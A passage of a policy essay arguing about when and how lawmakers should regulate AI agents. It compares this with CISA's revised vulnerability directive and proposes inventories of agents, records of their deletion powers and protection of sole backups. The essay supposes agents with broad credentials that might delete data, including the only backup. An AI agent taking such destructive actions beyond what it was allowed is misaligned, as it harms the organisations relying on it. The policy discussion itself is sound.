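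Supporters of early rules rightly point out that governments can revise them. CISA's 2021 directive gave many flaws similar deadlines. Its replacement, *BOD 26-04* (2026), ranks flaws by factors such as whether the machine is exposed to the internet and whether an attacker could automate the whole attack. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, while agencies can defer work on low-risk flaws. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch. But the revision took more than four years even though it didn't need a vote in Congress, and a statute would usually be harder to change.

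Waiting also makes safeguards harder to adopt. Snowflake had to postpone its deadline while customers replaced applications that depended on passwords. Companies are now building systems around agents with broad credentials, and every month of delay adds to what they will have to rebuild.

Which safeguard a law requires matters more than how quickly the law is passed. Lawmakers could reasonably require companies to list their agents and record what each can delete, because that would be useful whatever the next failure looks like. They could also require that no agent be able to delete the only backup, and let companies decide how to ensure this. I would be much more hesitant about a law that specified a particular monitoring method or required human approval for a fixed list of actions, because those safeguards are changing quickly and there is still little evidence on which ones work.
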